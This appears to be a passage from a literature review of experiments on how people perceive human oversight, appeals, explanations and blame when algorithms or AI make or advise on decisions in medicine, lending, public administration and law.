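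The score of −26.39 probably exaggerates the effect of leaving humans out. Those descriptions explicitly said that the organisation neither told citizens about the program nor provided oversight. This makes the program sound secretive as well as automated, so notification is the better comparison.

Decisions by people scored −8.72 on average, nearly 18 points below algorithmic decisions with an overseer. This doesn't mean that people generally prefer a supervised algorithm to a human official, because the human decision-makers in the descriptions had no overseer. Also, in half of the descriptions, the decision-makers used general data about people's online browsing, which lowered the scores of human decisions by 23 points and those of algorithmic decisions by only 8. Since this applied to only half of the descriptions, it would explain about 7 points of the gap.

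Waldman and Martin call the hired professional a "human in the loop", but the descriptions did not mention any power to change a decision. Participants may have assumed that power, or the word "oversee" may have been enough to reassure them. Naomi Aoki studied this kind of reassurance directly in an online experiment. The paper's title, as given in the University of Tokyo's *Faculty news*, begins "The importance of the assurance that 'humans are still in the decision loop'", and the paper links that assurance to public trust in AI. An authority can truthfully give this assurance even if its oversight is only nominal.

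### Patients and doctors

Most of the recent research on people affected by decisions concerns medicine. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) traced people's reluctance to use medical AI to "uniqueness neglect", the belief that AI cannot account for what is unusual about them. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted AI more strongly. The resistance disappeared when the AI only supported a human provider's decision instead of replacing it.

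This is weaker support for leaving doctors the final say than it seems, because the original comparison assumed that human and machine were equally good. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) reanalysed the data and found that people clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had performed better than the human. Longoni and colleagues replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* (2020) that they had only ever meant "all else equal". They argued that patients weigh the type of provider against other considerations, including performance, and so can prefer a machine that is good enough. The two sides therefore disagree about little. Patients value a doctor's final say, but they will give it up for other benefits, such as better performance.

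In *Patients' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence Acceptance, Challenges, and Use in Medical Care*, a qualitative study from 2025, participants treated a human's authority over the decision as a precondition for using AI at all. They thought doctors could better judge whether a result suited an individual patient. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a 2026 protocol for an experiment on facial surgery, summarizes recent surveys as showing that patients are comfortable with AI provided that a doctor supervises the final decision.

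When people choose between complete descriptions of care, supervision seems to be one advantage among several rather than a requirement. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,000 adults in the United States for *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*. According to NEJM Clinician, participants imagined that an AI system had diagnosed a rash, then compared two versions of the visit and picked the one they trusted more. Trust rose when a clinician was present, and also with better performance by the AI, approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, national or local certification, and representative training data. Bracic told EndoAI (2026) that performance had, surprisingly, mattered most. She said the team chose to measure how each feature changed people's choices instead of asking them what they thought was important.

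People who say during a focus group that a human must be involved can still choose a machine without one when they have to pick between human involvement and greater accuracy.

*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, a survey experiment from January 2026, measured willingness to use an AI device separately from trust in it. Telling people that a health professional would oversee the device multiplied the odds that they intended to use it by 1.47. The figure was 1.59 for high rather than low performance and 1.73 for regulatory approval, though the margins of error overlap too much to rank the three. Hearing about oversight also made people less likely to want a second opinion. But only expert endorsement and high performance raised trust in the device's results. Similarly, forecasters chose an adjustable model more often but had no more confidence in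 it. A patient can reasonably accept a device they don't fully trust if they expect a professional to catch its mistakes.

One experiment found that stressing a doctor's final say did not make patients more willing to choose AI. In half of the scenarios in *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (2023), a primary care doctor emphasised that they would explain the AI's advice and incorporate it into the treatment decision. The lack of effect surprised the researchers, but patients may already have assumed that their doctor would stay in charge.

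How the doctor uses the AI may matter more than who formally decides. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked 489 people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. The doctor always made the final diagnosis. For some participants, the AI only highlighted features in images of the retina, while for others it also suggested a diagnosis. Trust in the decision averaged 5.37 out of 7 in the first group and 5.00 in the second. The second group also found the doctor less trustworthy, but they were not significantly less willing to follow the advice.

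A second experiment, with 570 people, varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output. The suggested diagnosis lowered trust if the doctor viewed it alongside the images, but not if the doctor had examined the images first. In written answers, participants worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor's judgment. The doctor could reject the AI's diagnosis in every version, so the power to reject it was not enough to reassure people. They also wanted the doctor to form an independent opinion, much as Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants preferred an official who analysed every case.

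### Stakes and types of task

Waldman and Martin provide the clearest evidence that human oversight matters more when the stakes are high. Compared with notification alone, a professional overseer raised legitimacy by 19 points for parole decisions, 17 for police patrols, 13 for health services and 9 for school funding. For pothole repairs, the gain was about 2 points and not statistically significant. The researchers had predicted that oversight would help least with important decisions. With an overseer, legitimacy no longer differed significantly by type of decision.

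However, people do not always favour humans when the stakes are high. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a study by Araujo and colleagues in which people rated algorithms as fairer than humans when decisions had severe consequences. The findings are compatible, because a person might prefer an algorithm to an unsupervised official and still want someone to supervise the algorithm. *Diverse patients' attitudes* reports resistance to AI for both milder and more serious illness.

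It is also unclear how much people's views depend on whether the decision is about themselves. Longoni and colleagues found that resistance to medical AI disappeared when the patient was somebody else. But when Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked people whether they would want each procedure for a decision about themselves and for the public, the answers hardly differed. The findings may differ because a medical diagnosis feels more personal than a school place.

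The type of task also seems to matter. In Nagtegaal's study, public employees thought humans were fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, and algorithms fairer for simple ones. People's opinion of the human matters too. For policing, the human's fairness rating fell to the same level as the algorithm's. Predicting crime is arguably simpler than predicting how a pupil will develop, but that alone would not explain such a large drop. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that Americans had lost trust in the police after repeated abuses, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020. For school admissions, the human decision-maker was a board, which may have seemed fairer than a single officer.

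People may accept automation only up to a threshold. *More AI, Less Care-Seeking?*, a 2026 survey experiment on family doctors in China, varied how deeply AI was involved in care. People's intention to see the doctor was fairly stable at low levels of AI involvement and dropped sharply once AI became the main decision-maker. If that holds elsewhere, a clinic could add several AI tools without losing patients' confidence, then lose much of that confidence after adding another.

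### Imagined decisions and unwelcome outcomes

Nearly all this evidence comes from hypothetical scenarios. Participants in the permit experiment had no real visa at stake, and those in the eye study only imagined being patients. Participants also had information that real applicants rarely have, such as the algorithm's error rate or how often the official analysed a case. Horvath and colleagues acknowledge that citizens may not have this information or look for it. They collected responses in December 2019, almost three years before the release of ChatGPT, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

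Hermstrüwer and Langenbach defend the method by citing research in which vignette studies predicted real behaviour remarkably well. Those studies encouraged people to compare different features, as the permit experiment did. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach showed each participant only one of the four procedures, so the defence applies less well to their results.

Another problem is that most participants had nothing to gain or lose from the procedure they judged. *AI Resource Allocation* (Esch, Werner and colleagues, 2025) came somewhat closer to a real decision. The researchers told 929 people in Germany that an AI system would allocate tasks at work, working-time arrangements, allotment gardens and kindergarten places between them and 40 others. Participants entered their preferences, waited while the system supposedly collected everyone else's, and received an official notice of the result.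 The other people were fictional, and the researchers decided at random which participants got what they wanted.

Getting the preferred option was the strongest predictor of perceived fairness, trust, acceptance and willingness to use the system again. It even raised ratings of how fair the procedure was, although winners and losers went through the same procedure. Explaining how the AI worked had no overall effect. People who saw a task as more mechanical rated the AI as fairer, and for ratings of the result's fairness, this link was stronger among those who had lost.

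Esch and colleagues did not include a human who made the allocation or could overrule it, so we don't know whether a reviewer would have softened the disappointment. Someone refused a kindergarten place might be glad that a person had looked at the case, or might find the refusal worse because a person had confirmed it. To find out, a council should compare successful applicants with and without human review, and do the same for unsuccessful ones. If it compares only the overall averages, and its reviewers approve more applications than the automated system does, it could mistake people's pleasure at getting a place for support for human review.

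## Is it the human, the right of appeal or the reasons given that people value?

Human review often comes with other safeguards. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, people subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result. Someone who wants "a human involved" may want a reviewer, a chance to argue their case, or just an explanation of why they were turned down. Experiments that vary these safeguards separately suggest that appeals and reasons improve perceived fairness more reliably than a human who only checks the machine's work, although a human who makes the decision can matter a lot.

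### A rejected loan

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people to judge how a bank had treated Kim, a fictional customer whose online loan application it had rejected. Kim wanted the money for either a house or a holiday. The researchers randomly varied three safeguards:

- Explanation: some participants saw how much each piece of information had counted and what would have got the loan approved. The others saw only what information Kim had supplied.
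- Human oversight: some read that a bank employee checked the algorithm's decision whenever its confidence was low. The others read that the process was fully automated.
- Appeal: some read that Kim could not appeal. Others read that Kim could object and add information, and the same system would reconsider. The rest read that Kim could ask a new person to make a fresh decision from the original information.

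Participants then answered seven questions about the fairness of the procedure, such as whether it was consistent and whether Kim had a say. The right to appeal clearly raised these ratings, explaining about 14% of the variation left unexplained by the other factors. Human oversight had no detectable effect, and the data were about seven times as likely if oversight made no difference as if it did. Explanations improved ratings of the information Kim received, but had little effect on ratings of the procedure. The right to appeal helped about equally with and without human oversight.

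Part of the appeal effect comes from the questionnaire itself. One of the seven questions was whether the process allowed for correction, which is nearly the same as asking whether Kim could appeal, and appeals made by far the biggest difference there. Appeals also improved ratings of how much say Kim had in the process, so the wording of that one question can't fully explain the effect. But participants in the no-appeal group read that time constraints ruled out any challenge, which may have made the bank sound unusually high-handed.

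The finding about oversight concerns a limited form of it. The employee checked only low-confidence decisions, so many applicants might never have a person look at their file. The experiment had about 130 people in each group, so it could also have missed an effect as small as the one Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found for an official who usually relied on the algorithm. Still, Yurrita and colleagues cite an earlier study by Wang and colleagues that also found no evidence that people thought decisions were fairer when a human supervised every one than when they were fully automated.

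In written comments, 75 participants wanted more human involvement, including some who had read about the bank employee. But 47 said leaving humans out made the process faster, and 39 thought using an algorithm helped remove human bias. Oversight did not raise the rating on any of the seven questions, and it seemed to slightly lower the ratings for consistency and lack of bias.

### Deciding rather than checking

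A later study from the same university, Delft, did find a large effect of human involvement. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) began with a system Amsterdam had planned for detecting illegal holiday rentals. The researchers interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes and might one day face such a system. Most were optimistic about using AI, especially to screen reports, but several wanted civil servants to correct its errors. Thirteen judged the decision-maker's goodwill by whether a human took part. One said owners might lie to a civil servant but should still get a chance to defend themselves.

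The researchers then asked 223 other people to read about a city that used AI to investigate reported properties. In one version, a civil servant evaluated the AI's output and decided whether to send the owner a warning. In the other, the AI's output alone determined whether the warning went out. The researchers also varied whether the AI applied fixed rules or calculated a probability, and whether it used public records or camera footage.

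Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the people affected) and integrity (adherence to acceptable principles). Only the civil servant's involvement clearly changed these ratings. It explained 32% of the variation in perceived ability, 18% in benevolence and 24% in integrity, although the researchers had not planned the integrity comparison in advance. Participants saw little goodwill even when the civil servant was involved. Average benevolence was −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −1.68 without the civil servant.

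Participants also rated the process about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale when the civil servant decided. The researchers' analysis suggests that this was because people thought the decision-maker was more able and had more integrity. That is plausible, but the researchers did not randomise those opinions, so people could instead have thought better of the decision-maker because they found the process fairer.

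Some of the experiment's results did not match what the interviews suggested. Twenty of the 21 interviewees judged integrity by the basis for the decision, and they wanted to know which rule an owner had supposedly broken. But in the experiment, a system that applied rules scored no higher for integrity overall than one that calculated a probability. There was weak evidence that the effect of using rules depended on where the data came from.

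A person could overrule the algorithm in both the loan and rental experiments, so the power to overrule can't by itself explain why only one found an effect. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that the person's role explains the difference. The bank employee supervised an algorithm that made the decisions, while the civil servant made the decisions with advice from an algorithm. This explanation fits Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's finding that people preferred an official who analysed every case.

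But the two experiments differed in other ways. One involved a bank refusing a loan, and the other a government accusing someone of breaking the law. Participants in the rental experiment also answered 17 questions about the decision-maker before rating fairness, which may have drawn their attention to the civil servant. A cleaner test would use one setting and change only whether the human checks or decides.

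### What people want from an appeal

In the loan experiment, the two kinds of appeal improved ratings of the procedure by about the same amount. Only the question about ethics showed any sign of a difference, and there participants seemed to prefer a fresh decision by a human. Neither kind made participants feel that Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for having a say was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 when Kim could add information and −0.65 when a new person would decide. Ratings of Kim's influence over the result were also negative in all three groups.

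Other experiments had different results. Yurrita and colleagues describe one by Lyons and colleagues in which people thought an appeal was fairest if they could add new information, because it gave them a voice. Those participants compared several kinds of appeal, whereas each participant in the loan experiment saw at most one. People may notice what an appeal lacks only when they see a better one. Yurrita and colleagues also cite Vaccaro and colleagues, who tested several appeal designs and found that none improved perceived fairness. The evidence that appeals help is therefore less settled than the loan experiment alone suggests.

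People generally prefer a human to hear their appeal. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, argue that people prefer this because they want a favourable result and think a human is easier to influence. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives preferred human review more strongly. Participants valued interacting with the reviewer because it let them influence the decision and make sure the reviewer understood them.

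If this is right, the people affected value a human reviewer partly because a human can be persuaded. This may help someone whose unusual circumstances the algorithm missed, but it would also favour people who argue well. Some participants in the loan experiment asked for a chance to discuss or negotiate with a person, while others liked the process because it treated everybody the same.

The preference for a human has limits too. When people had to make trade-offs in the earlier experiment by Lyons and colleagues, they put the type and speed of the review ahead of who conducted it. A bank with a slow human appeal process might therefore please customers more by speeding it up, or by letting them submit new evidence, than by advertising that a human handles it.

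### Reasons

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested whether giving reasons could make up for the absence of a human. They showed 4,250 people in Germany letters about three public decisions: an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister, a mother's application for a bilingual daycare place, and a graduate's application for a master's degree in psychology. Some letters carried an official's signature. The others were unsigned and stated that the decision was fully automated.

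The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, every letter told the mother that her child would not get a place. Some gave no reason, and others added only that the decision followed "the applicable regulations", which gave her no useful information. A third version described the general criteria for allocating places. The last two versions added something specific to her case, either that she could have been offered a place if she had considered centres further away, or that the centres she chose were full.

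Participants rated the fairness of the result and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table below uses their estimates to compare each letter with a signed letter that gave no reasons. The estimates adjust for participants' age, gender, education and whether they had children.

| Reasons in the letter | Signed by an official | Fully automated |
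|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 |
| "The applicable regulations" | +0.40 | −0.28 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | −0.10 |
| What would have changed the outcome | +0.74 | +0.53 |
| Why the case turned out as it did | +0.82 | +0.64 |

Participants rated human decisions as fairer overall, but giving specific reasons reduced the gap from 0.58 points to about 0.2. The gap almost disappeared for university admissions but only narrowed for daycare places. Participants also rated an automated decision with specific reasons as fairer than a human decision with none. An authority that can make only one improvement might therefore do more for perceived fairness by explaining its automated decisions than by having an official sign them.

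Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply. None of the letters described an official who could overrule an algorithm, so the experiment compares giving reasons with having a human decide, not with letting a human overrule. The reasons were also unusually simple. "There were no places left" is easy to understand, but a decision by a system that combines hundreds of pieces of data may not have an equally short and truthful explanation. Henning and Langenbach acknowledge that some machine-learning models are too opaque for anyone to say which inputs caused a result.

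The empty phrase about regulations also raised ratings for both human and automated decisions. When a human decided on university admissions, the phrase raised ratings about as much as a specific explanation did. People sometimes give credit for something that looks like a reason without checking whether it explains anything, and they may treat claims of human oversight the same way.

### When people are only told that a human is involved

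In a hiring experiment, falsely telling people that a human had checked the recommendations was enough to change their behaviour. Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, asked 181 people to act as team leaders and rate three job applicants. After giving a first rating, participants saw a recommendation and could revise their rating. Everyone saw the same recommendations, but the researchers varied how they described the source.

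The average weight of advice was 0.06 among people who received only the AI's recommendation and 0.33 among those told, falsely, that an experienced colleague had verified it. The average was 0.30 among people who could set the AI's priorities, though their settings secretly had no effect, and 0.25 among those who believed a colleague had used the AI to produce the recommendation. Only the difference between the supposedly verified recommendation and the AI's recommendation alone was statistically significant by the researchers' strict standard.

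The result is fragile. Its p-value of 0.011 was only just below the threshold of 0.0125, and the reported statistics imply 187 participants rather than 181. The plain AI's 0.06 is also very low compared with the 0.45 that Logg and colleagues found for algorithmic advice, so part of the difference may come from an unusually sceptical comparison group. The experiment measured how much users relied on the AI, not how fair applicants thought it was, but it still shows that participants could be influenced by a check that never happened.

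Mentioning a human doesn't always help. Zysk and colleagues cite a study by Reis and colleagues in which people rated advice from a human who used AI about the same as advice from AI alone and lower than purely human advice. They also cite work by Haupt and colleagues in which customers reacted better when it was clear that a human controlled the AI. How clearly the human is in charge seems to matter, as it may have in the rental experiment.

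People can therefore distinguish between kinds of oversight when somebody describes them, but none of these experiments tested whether they can detect nominal oversight in practice. An applicant who reads that "a member of staff reviews every decision" can't see whether the reviewer spends 20 minutes on each file or approves them all without looking. Researchers could give everyone the same assurance, then tell some participants how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they change the result. If these details changed ratings a lot, that would suggest that the assurance alone had left people with the wrong impression.

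In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations already exploit this ignorance. They use "humanwashing", by analogy with "greenwashing", for language that makes an AI system sound safe by mentioning a human without saying what the human does. They add that organisations may have a legal reason to give a person a token role, because some GDPR protections apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. They offer no new data on how common humanwashing is or whether it deceives the public, and they propose surveys and workplace observation to find out what reviewers actually do.

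They trace the problem partly to the word "loop". In robotics, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine, so a human who monitors and adjusts it is literally part of a loop. A system that scores loan applications usually has no such return path. They add that a friend who keeps you "in the loop" only keeps you informed, which is much less than giving you control. The historical point is less persuasive than the one about vagueness, because a bank that said "a human reviews your application" would avoid the metaphor and could still mislead people about what the review involved.

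A right to choose or appeal can be just as hollow. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI can give people the appearance of a meaningful choice while weakening their ability to make one. Ji is mainly concerned with choices that shape a life, such as a career, where a system's rankings and predictions can make one future seem realistic and hide others. Ji also criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on the judge, doctor or caseworker, and argues that it matters at least as much whether the person being judged can understand, question and reshape the decision. The argument is philosophical and doesn't establish how often people are under this illusion.

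There is some evidence that people can have a right to challenge a decision but be unable to use it. *Contestability on the Margins*, a qualitative study of access to land ownership in rural India and affordable housing in American cities, found that people needed to know why they had been refused, but that this wasn't enough, because some were afraid to contest the decision or had no access to legal knowledge. People often depended on lawyers or charity workers for help pursuing a case. The study also questions the assumption that human review is enough to make an algorithmic system accountable. Yurrita reports in a companion paper that property owners in the Delft interviews likewise wanted help understanding and contesting a decision, and clarity about who was responsible.

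## How does the power to overrule change moral judgments and blame?

People object less to a machine's part in a moral decision when a person has the final say. But the machine's advice can still sway that person, and if both make a mistake, observers tend to blame the human more. Mock jurors also judge doctors more harshly for overruling an AI than for following it.

### Advising and deciding

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how permissible it was for a human or a computer to make various life-changing decisions. For parole decisions, a committee scored 3.42 and a supercomputer 1.80. For a decision to perform risky surgery on an injured child, a doctor scored 2.81 and a computer 1.91 when the child died. The doctor still scored higher when the surgery succeeded (3.43 compared with 2.71), so fear of bad results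 can't fully explain the objection to computers making these decisions.

Bigman and Gray suggest that people object to machines making moral decisions because machines seem unable to think and, especially, to feel. Participants who saw less of a mind in the decision-maker found its decisions less permissible, but this is only a correlation. When the researchers gave a computer an expressive voice and a script about its emotions, people thought it more capable of feeling but did not find its decisions significantly more permissible.

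Bigman and Gray also asked 100 people who should decide about the child's surgery. Of these, 64 wanted the doctor to decide with advice from the computer, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and only 4 wanted the computer to decide. The study is small, and Bigman and Gray call it relatively inconclusive, but the gap between 64 and 4 is hard to dismiss.

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about who should receive donated kidneys. Many participants recognised flaws in human moral judgment and hoped AI could reduce them, but several still wanted a human expert to make the final decision. They worried about errors, bias against marginalised groups, and a lack of empathy.

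In *Capable but Amoral?*, Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) tested a smaller difference with 428 participants, who played drone operators in a computer simulation. In one group an expert advised and the participant decided, while in the other the expert decided and the participant could veto the decision. Some participants dealt with where to deliver gas masks after a chemical explosion, and others with where to shoot down a terrorist drone heading for a football stadium. Each participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI, with 30 seconds for each.

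The expert's role made no significant difference to how much participants trusted either expert or how often they went along with them. The effect on reliance was close to significance (p = 0.068), so there may be a modest effect. This result is compatible with Bigman and Gray's findings, because Tolmeijer's participants could overrule the expert in both groups. The result suggests that once people have that power, they care less whether they use it by choosing or by vetoing.

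Participants rated the AI as more capable than the human expert (5.66 compared with 5.15) but less morally trustworthy (4.46 compared with 5.00). On average, about 121 participants said a given moral quality, such as sincerity, did not apply to the AI, compared with about 45 for the human. Despite these doubts, participants did not overrule the AI more often than the human. By the fourth decision, 38% switched away from the AI's choice and 43% from the human's.

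People may still blame a machine that only gives advice. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), people disapproved when a robot advised letting a group die to protect one person. Earlier studies found the same disapproval of robots that made this choice themselves.

### How readily people follow moral advice

Leaving the decision to a person is most reassuring if that person thinks independently. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022), in *Zombies in the Loop?*, tested this in three experiments with 1,593 people in the United States. Participants faced a choice between a friend and a stranger. For example, a recruiter who had to hire one of them thought the stranger was more suitable but felt obliged to the friend. Before choosing, participants received randomly assigned advice that favouring the friend was either acceptable or unacceptable. They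 knew that nobody would find out whether they had followed it.

They rated how strongly they leaned towards the stranger from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted any score below 50 as a decision for the friend.

| Source of the advice | Chose the friend when told it was unacceptable | Chose the friend when told it was acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial human | 23% | 43% |
| Algorithm modelled on impartial humans | 20% | 34% |
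| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 21% | 32% |
| Algorithm modelled on convicted criminals | 15% | 36% |
| Convicted criminal | 28% | 27% |

People ignored a convicted criminal's advice but followed an algorithm that imitated convicted criminals. The comparison is weaker because Krügel and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the algorithm and human groups. They ran the algorithm groups first, and the later human groups contained many more men. Adjusting for sex and other characteristics made little difference.

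About three-quarters of participants said they would have made the same judgment without any advice, while more than half thought the advice had influenced most other people. Krügel and colleagues see a risk that people deceive themselves, believing decisions are their own when they have largely taken them from a machine, but their figures don't establish this. The algorithms' advice shifted the share choosing the friend by between 11 and 21 percentage points, and about a quarter of participants admitted being influenced, which is more than enough to account for the shift. Others may have moved a little along the scale without noticing, but the experiment can't identify them.

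People's stated opinions of moral advice from machines are less favourable than its influence on them would suggest. In four studies with 2,604 people, Myers and Everett found a significant aversion to artificial moral advisers compared with human ones, according to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*. People were especially wary of advice that put the greater good first. Both findings could hold if people distrust an artificial moral adviser in general but still give weight to its advice when they face a hard choice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that a chatbot's advice also influences moral judgments.

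A decision can therefore seem more ethical because a person made it, without being any better. An applicant who learns that a human recruiter chose the friend may never know that an algorithm modelled on criminals recommended that choice. A decision can also seem less ethical because a computer made it. In Bigman and Gray's surgery study, people found the computer's decision less permissible than the same decision by a doctor, even though it cured the child.

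Tolmeijer's rescue-mission experiment can show how often people overruled an expert, but not whether doing so was more ethical, because the researchers deliberately picked dilemmas that divided people and the experts never gave clearly bad advice. For example, participants might have to choose between an 83% chance of saving 34 people and a 51% chance of saving 87. The second option saves more people on average (about 44 compared with 28), but carries a much higher risk of saving nobody.

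### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little real control over it. The human operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) provides some of the best evidence on how people divide this blame. Participants read about cars that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to monitor the first and step in if necessary. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver was heading for the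 pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene.

When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver, and whether the driver was a human or a machine made no significant difference. This counts against a simple version of the crumple zone, in which people blame a human just for being there.

The machine received less blame when a human driver also made a mistake. In the second study, a fully autonomous car that hit a pedestrian received an average blame rating of 75.56. When a human was supposed to be monitoring the car and also failed to act, the machine's rating was 59.50 for the same mistake. The human's rating, calculated from the researchers' regression, was about 70. The ratings combine blame with causal responsibility, and the machine's rating also includes the company that made it.

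Participants blamed the machine less, even though they could have blamed it as much as before and blamed the human as well. They did not think the machine was less competent than the human, so low expectations don't explain this. The effect was absent in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

Awad and colleagues connect their results to the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected a white trailer against a bright sky. Press coverage focused on the driver, including a rumour that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, for which there turned out to be no evidence. One crash can't show that the experimental findings hold more widely. But if jurors also tend to focus on the driver, lawsuits may put too little pressure on manufacturers, so the researchers suggest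 that national safety rules may be necessary.

The experiments do not test the most important part of Elish's idea, that people blame a human who had little control. The human monitor had a clear job and failed to do it, and it was unclear from the stories whether a real person would have had time to react. Researchers could test this better by telling some participants that the monitor had ten seconds to take over and others that the monitor had half a second. If both groups blamed the monitor equally, that would be strong evidence for the moral crumple zone.

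### Doctors who overrule an AI

Doctors usually have more time than drivers, and they can be sued whether they follow an AI or reject it. Some legal scholars had predicted that doctors would avoid unusual AI recommendations, because malpractice law favours standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how potential jurors would react. A sample of US adults read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times higher. The doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

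*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 adults in the United States and 1,358 in Germany. The table arranges both sets of ratings by the dose the patient received. Higher ratings mean that participants judged the decision more reasonable.

| Participants | Standard dose, following AI | Standard dose, overruling AI | Non-standard dose, following AI | Non-standard dose, overruling AI |
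|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

In the original study, overruling the AI lowered the reasonableness rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the non-standard dose lowered it by only 0.68, so people thought it less reasonable to overrule the AI and give the ordinary dose than to follow it and give five times as much. For a doctor who doubts an unusual recommendation, the study suggests that standard care offers less protection from being judged unreasonable than following the AI does.

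Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the general pattern held in the United States. But the penalty for overruling was much smaller, at 0.42 points for either dose. Americans may have become more sceptical of medical AI, but the two studies recruited participants through different companies and excluded many of them, so the change could have other causes. Among German adults, the penalty for overruling the AI was 0.30 points for the standard dose and almost zero for the other.

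German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors. These doctors were more lenient overall. On average, they gave 6.03 to a colleague who followed the AI's advice to give the standard dose and 5.79 to one who overruled the AI to give it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were harsher on a colleague who rejected the AI's recommendation of the standard dose (5.31).

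Radiologists can be blamed more for missing an abnormality when an AI has found it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged lawsuits against radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In one case, the radiologist failed to see bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, and half did when the AI had also missed the bleeding. When the AI had found it, nearly three-quarters did.

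Some of this extra blame may be deserved, because a radiologist who receives a warning has more reason to look again than one who doesn't. But jurors only hear about the overrides that went wrong. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans, 90 of them by mistake, and a radiologist correctly dismisses those 90 but also dismisses one real bleed. The lawsuit will be about that bleed, so the AI's warning will look much more reliable to the jurors than it did to the radiologist.

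Telling jurors about an AI's error rates can make them less likely to blame the radiologist. When the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third if participants learned how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people otherwise tend to assume AI is nearly perfect.

The number of times a radiologist reviews a scan also affects blame. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* describes a follow-up experiment in which 282 people acted as mock jurors. Nearly 75% found against a radiologist who had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice, although the error was the same. Participants may have seen the second review as a sign of care, much as people in the fairness experiments preferred an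 official who analysed every case. But a second review can be cursory, and a hospital could require one mainly for its effect on juries.

These results give doctors a reason not to overrule AI. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the radiology research, told Radiology Business, in *Medical malpractice and AI*, that disagreeing with AI is too risky, because a radiologist who disagrees and turns out to be wrong will have it used against them. If doctors avoid overruling AI for this reason, their oversight could become nominal. The mock-juror studies don't show that doctors behave this way. They also assume that a patient has already been harmed, but a doctor who is confident that a recommendation is dangerous can still reduce the risk of a lawsuit by rejecting it.

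The medical studies only partly support the idea of a moral crumple zone. Following the AI protected doctors, whereas Elish's idea implies that they would take the blame for its mistakes. But the protection was limited. When the AI also missed the brain bleed, half of the participants still held the radiologist liable, only slightly fewer than when there was no AI. The cases also put only the doctor on trial, so we can't tell from them how much people would have blamed the hospital or the company that made the AI.

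### How responsible reviewers feel

There is much less evidence on how responsible reviewers themselves feel. Tolmeijer and colleagues asked participants to rate how morally responsible various parties were for the harm in their missions, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). Participants held themselves about equally responsible whether they had worked with a human expert or an AI. They also did not feel significantly less responsible when they could only veto a decision than when they made it themselves.

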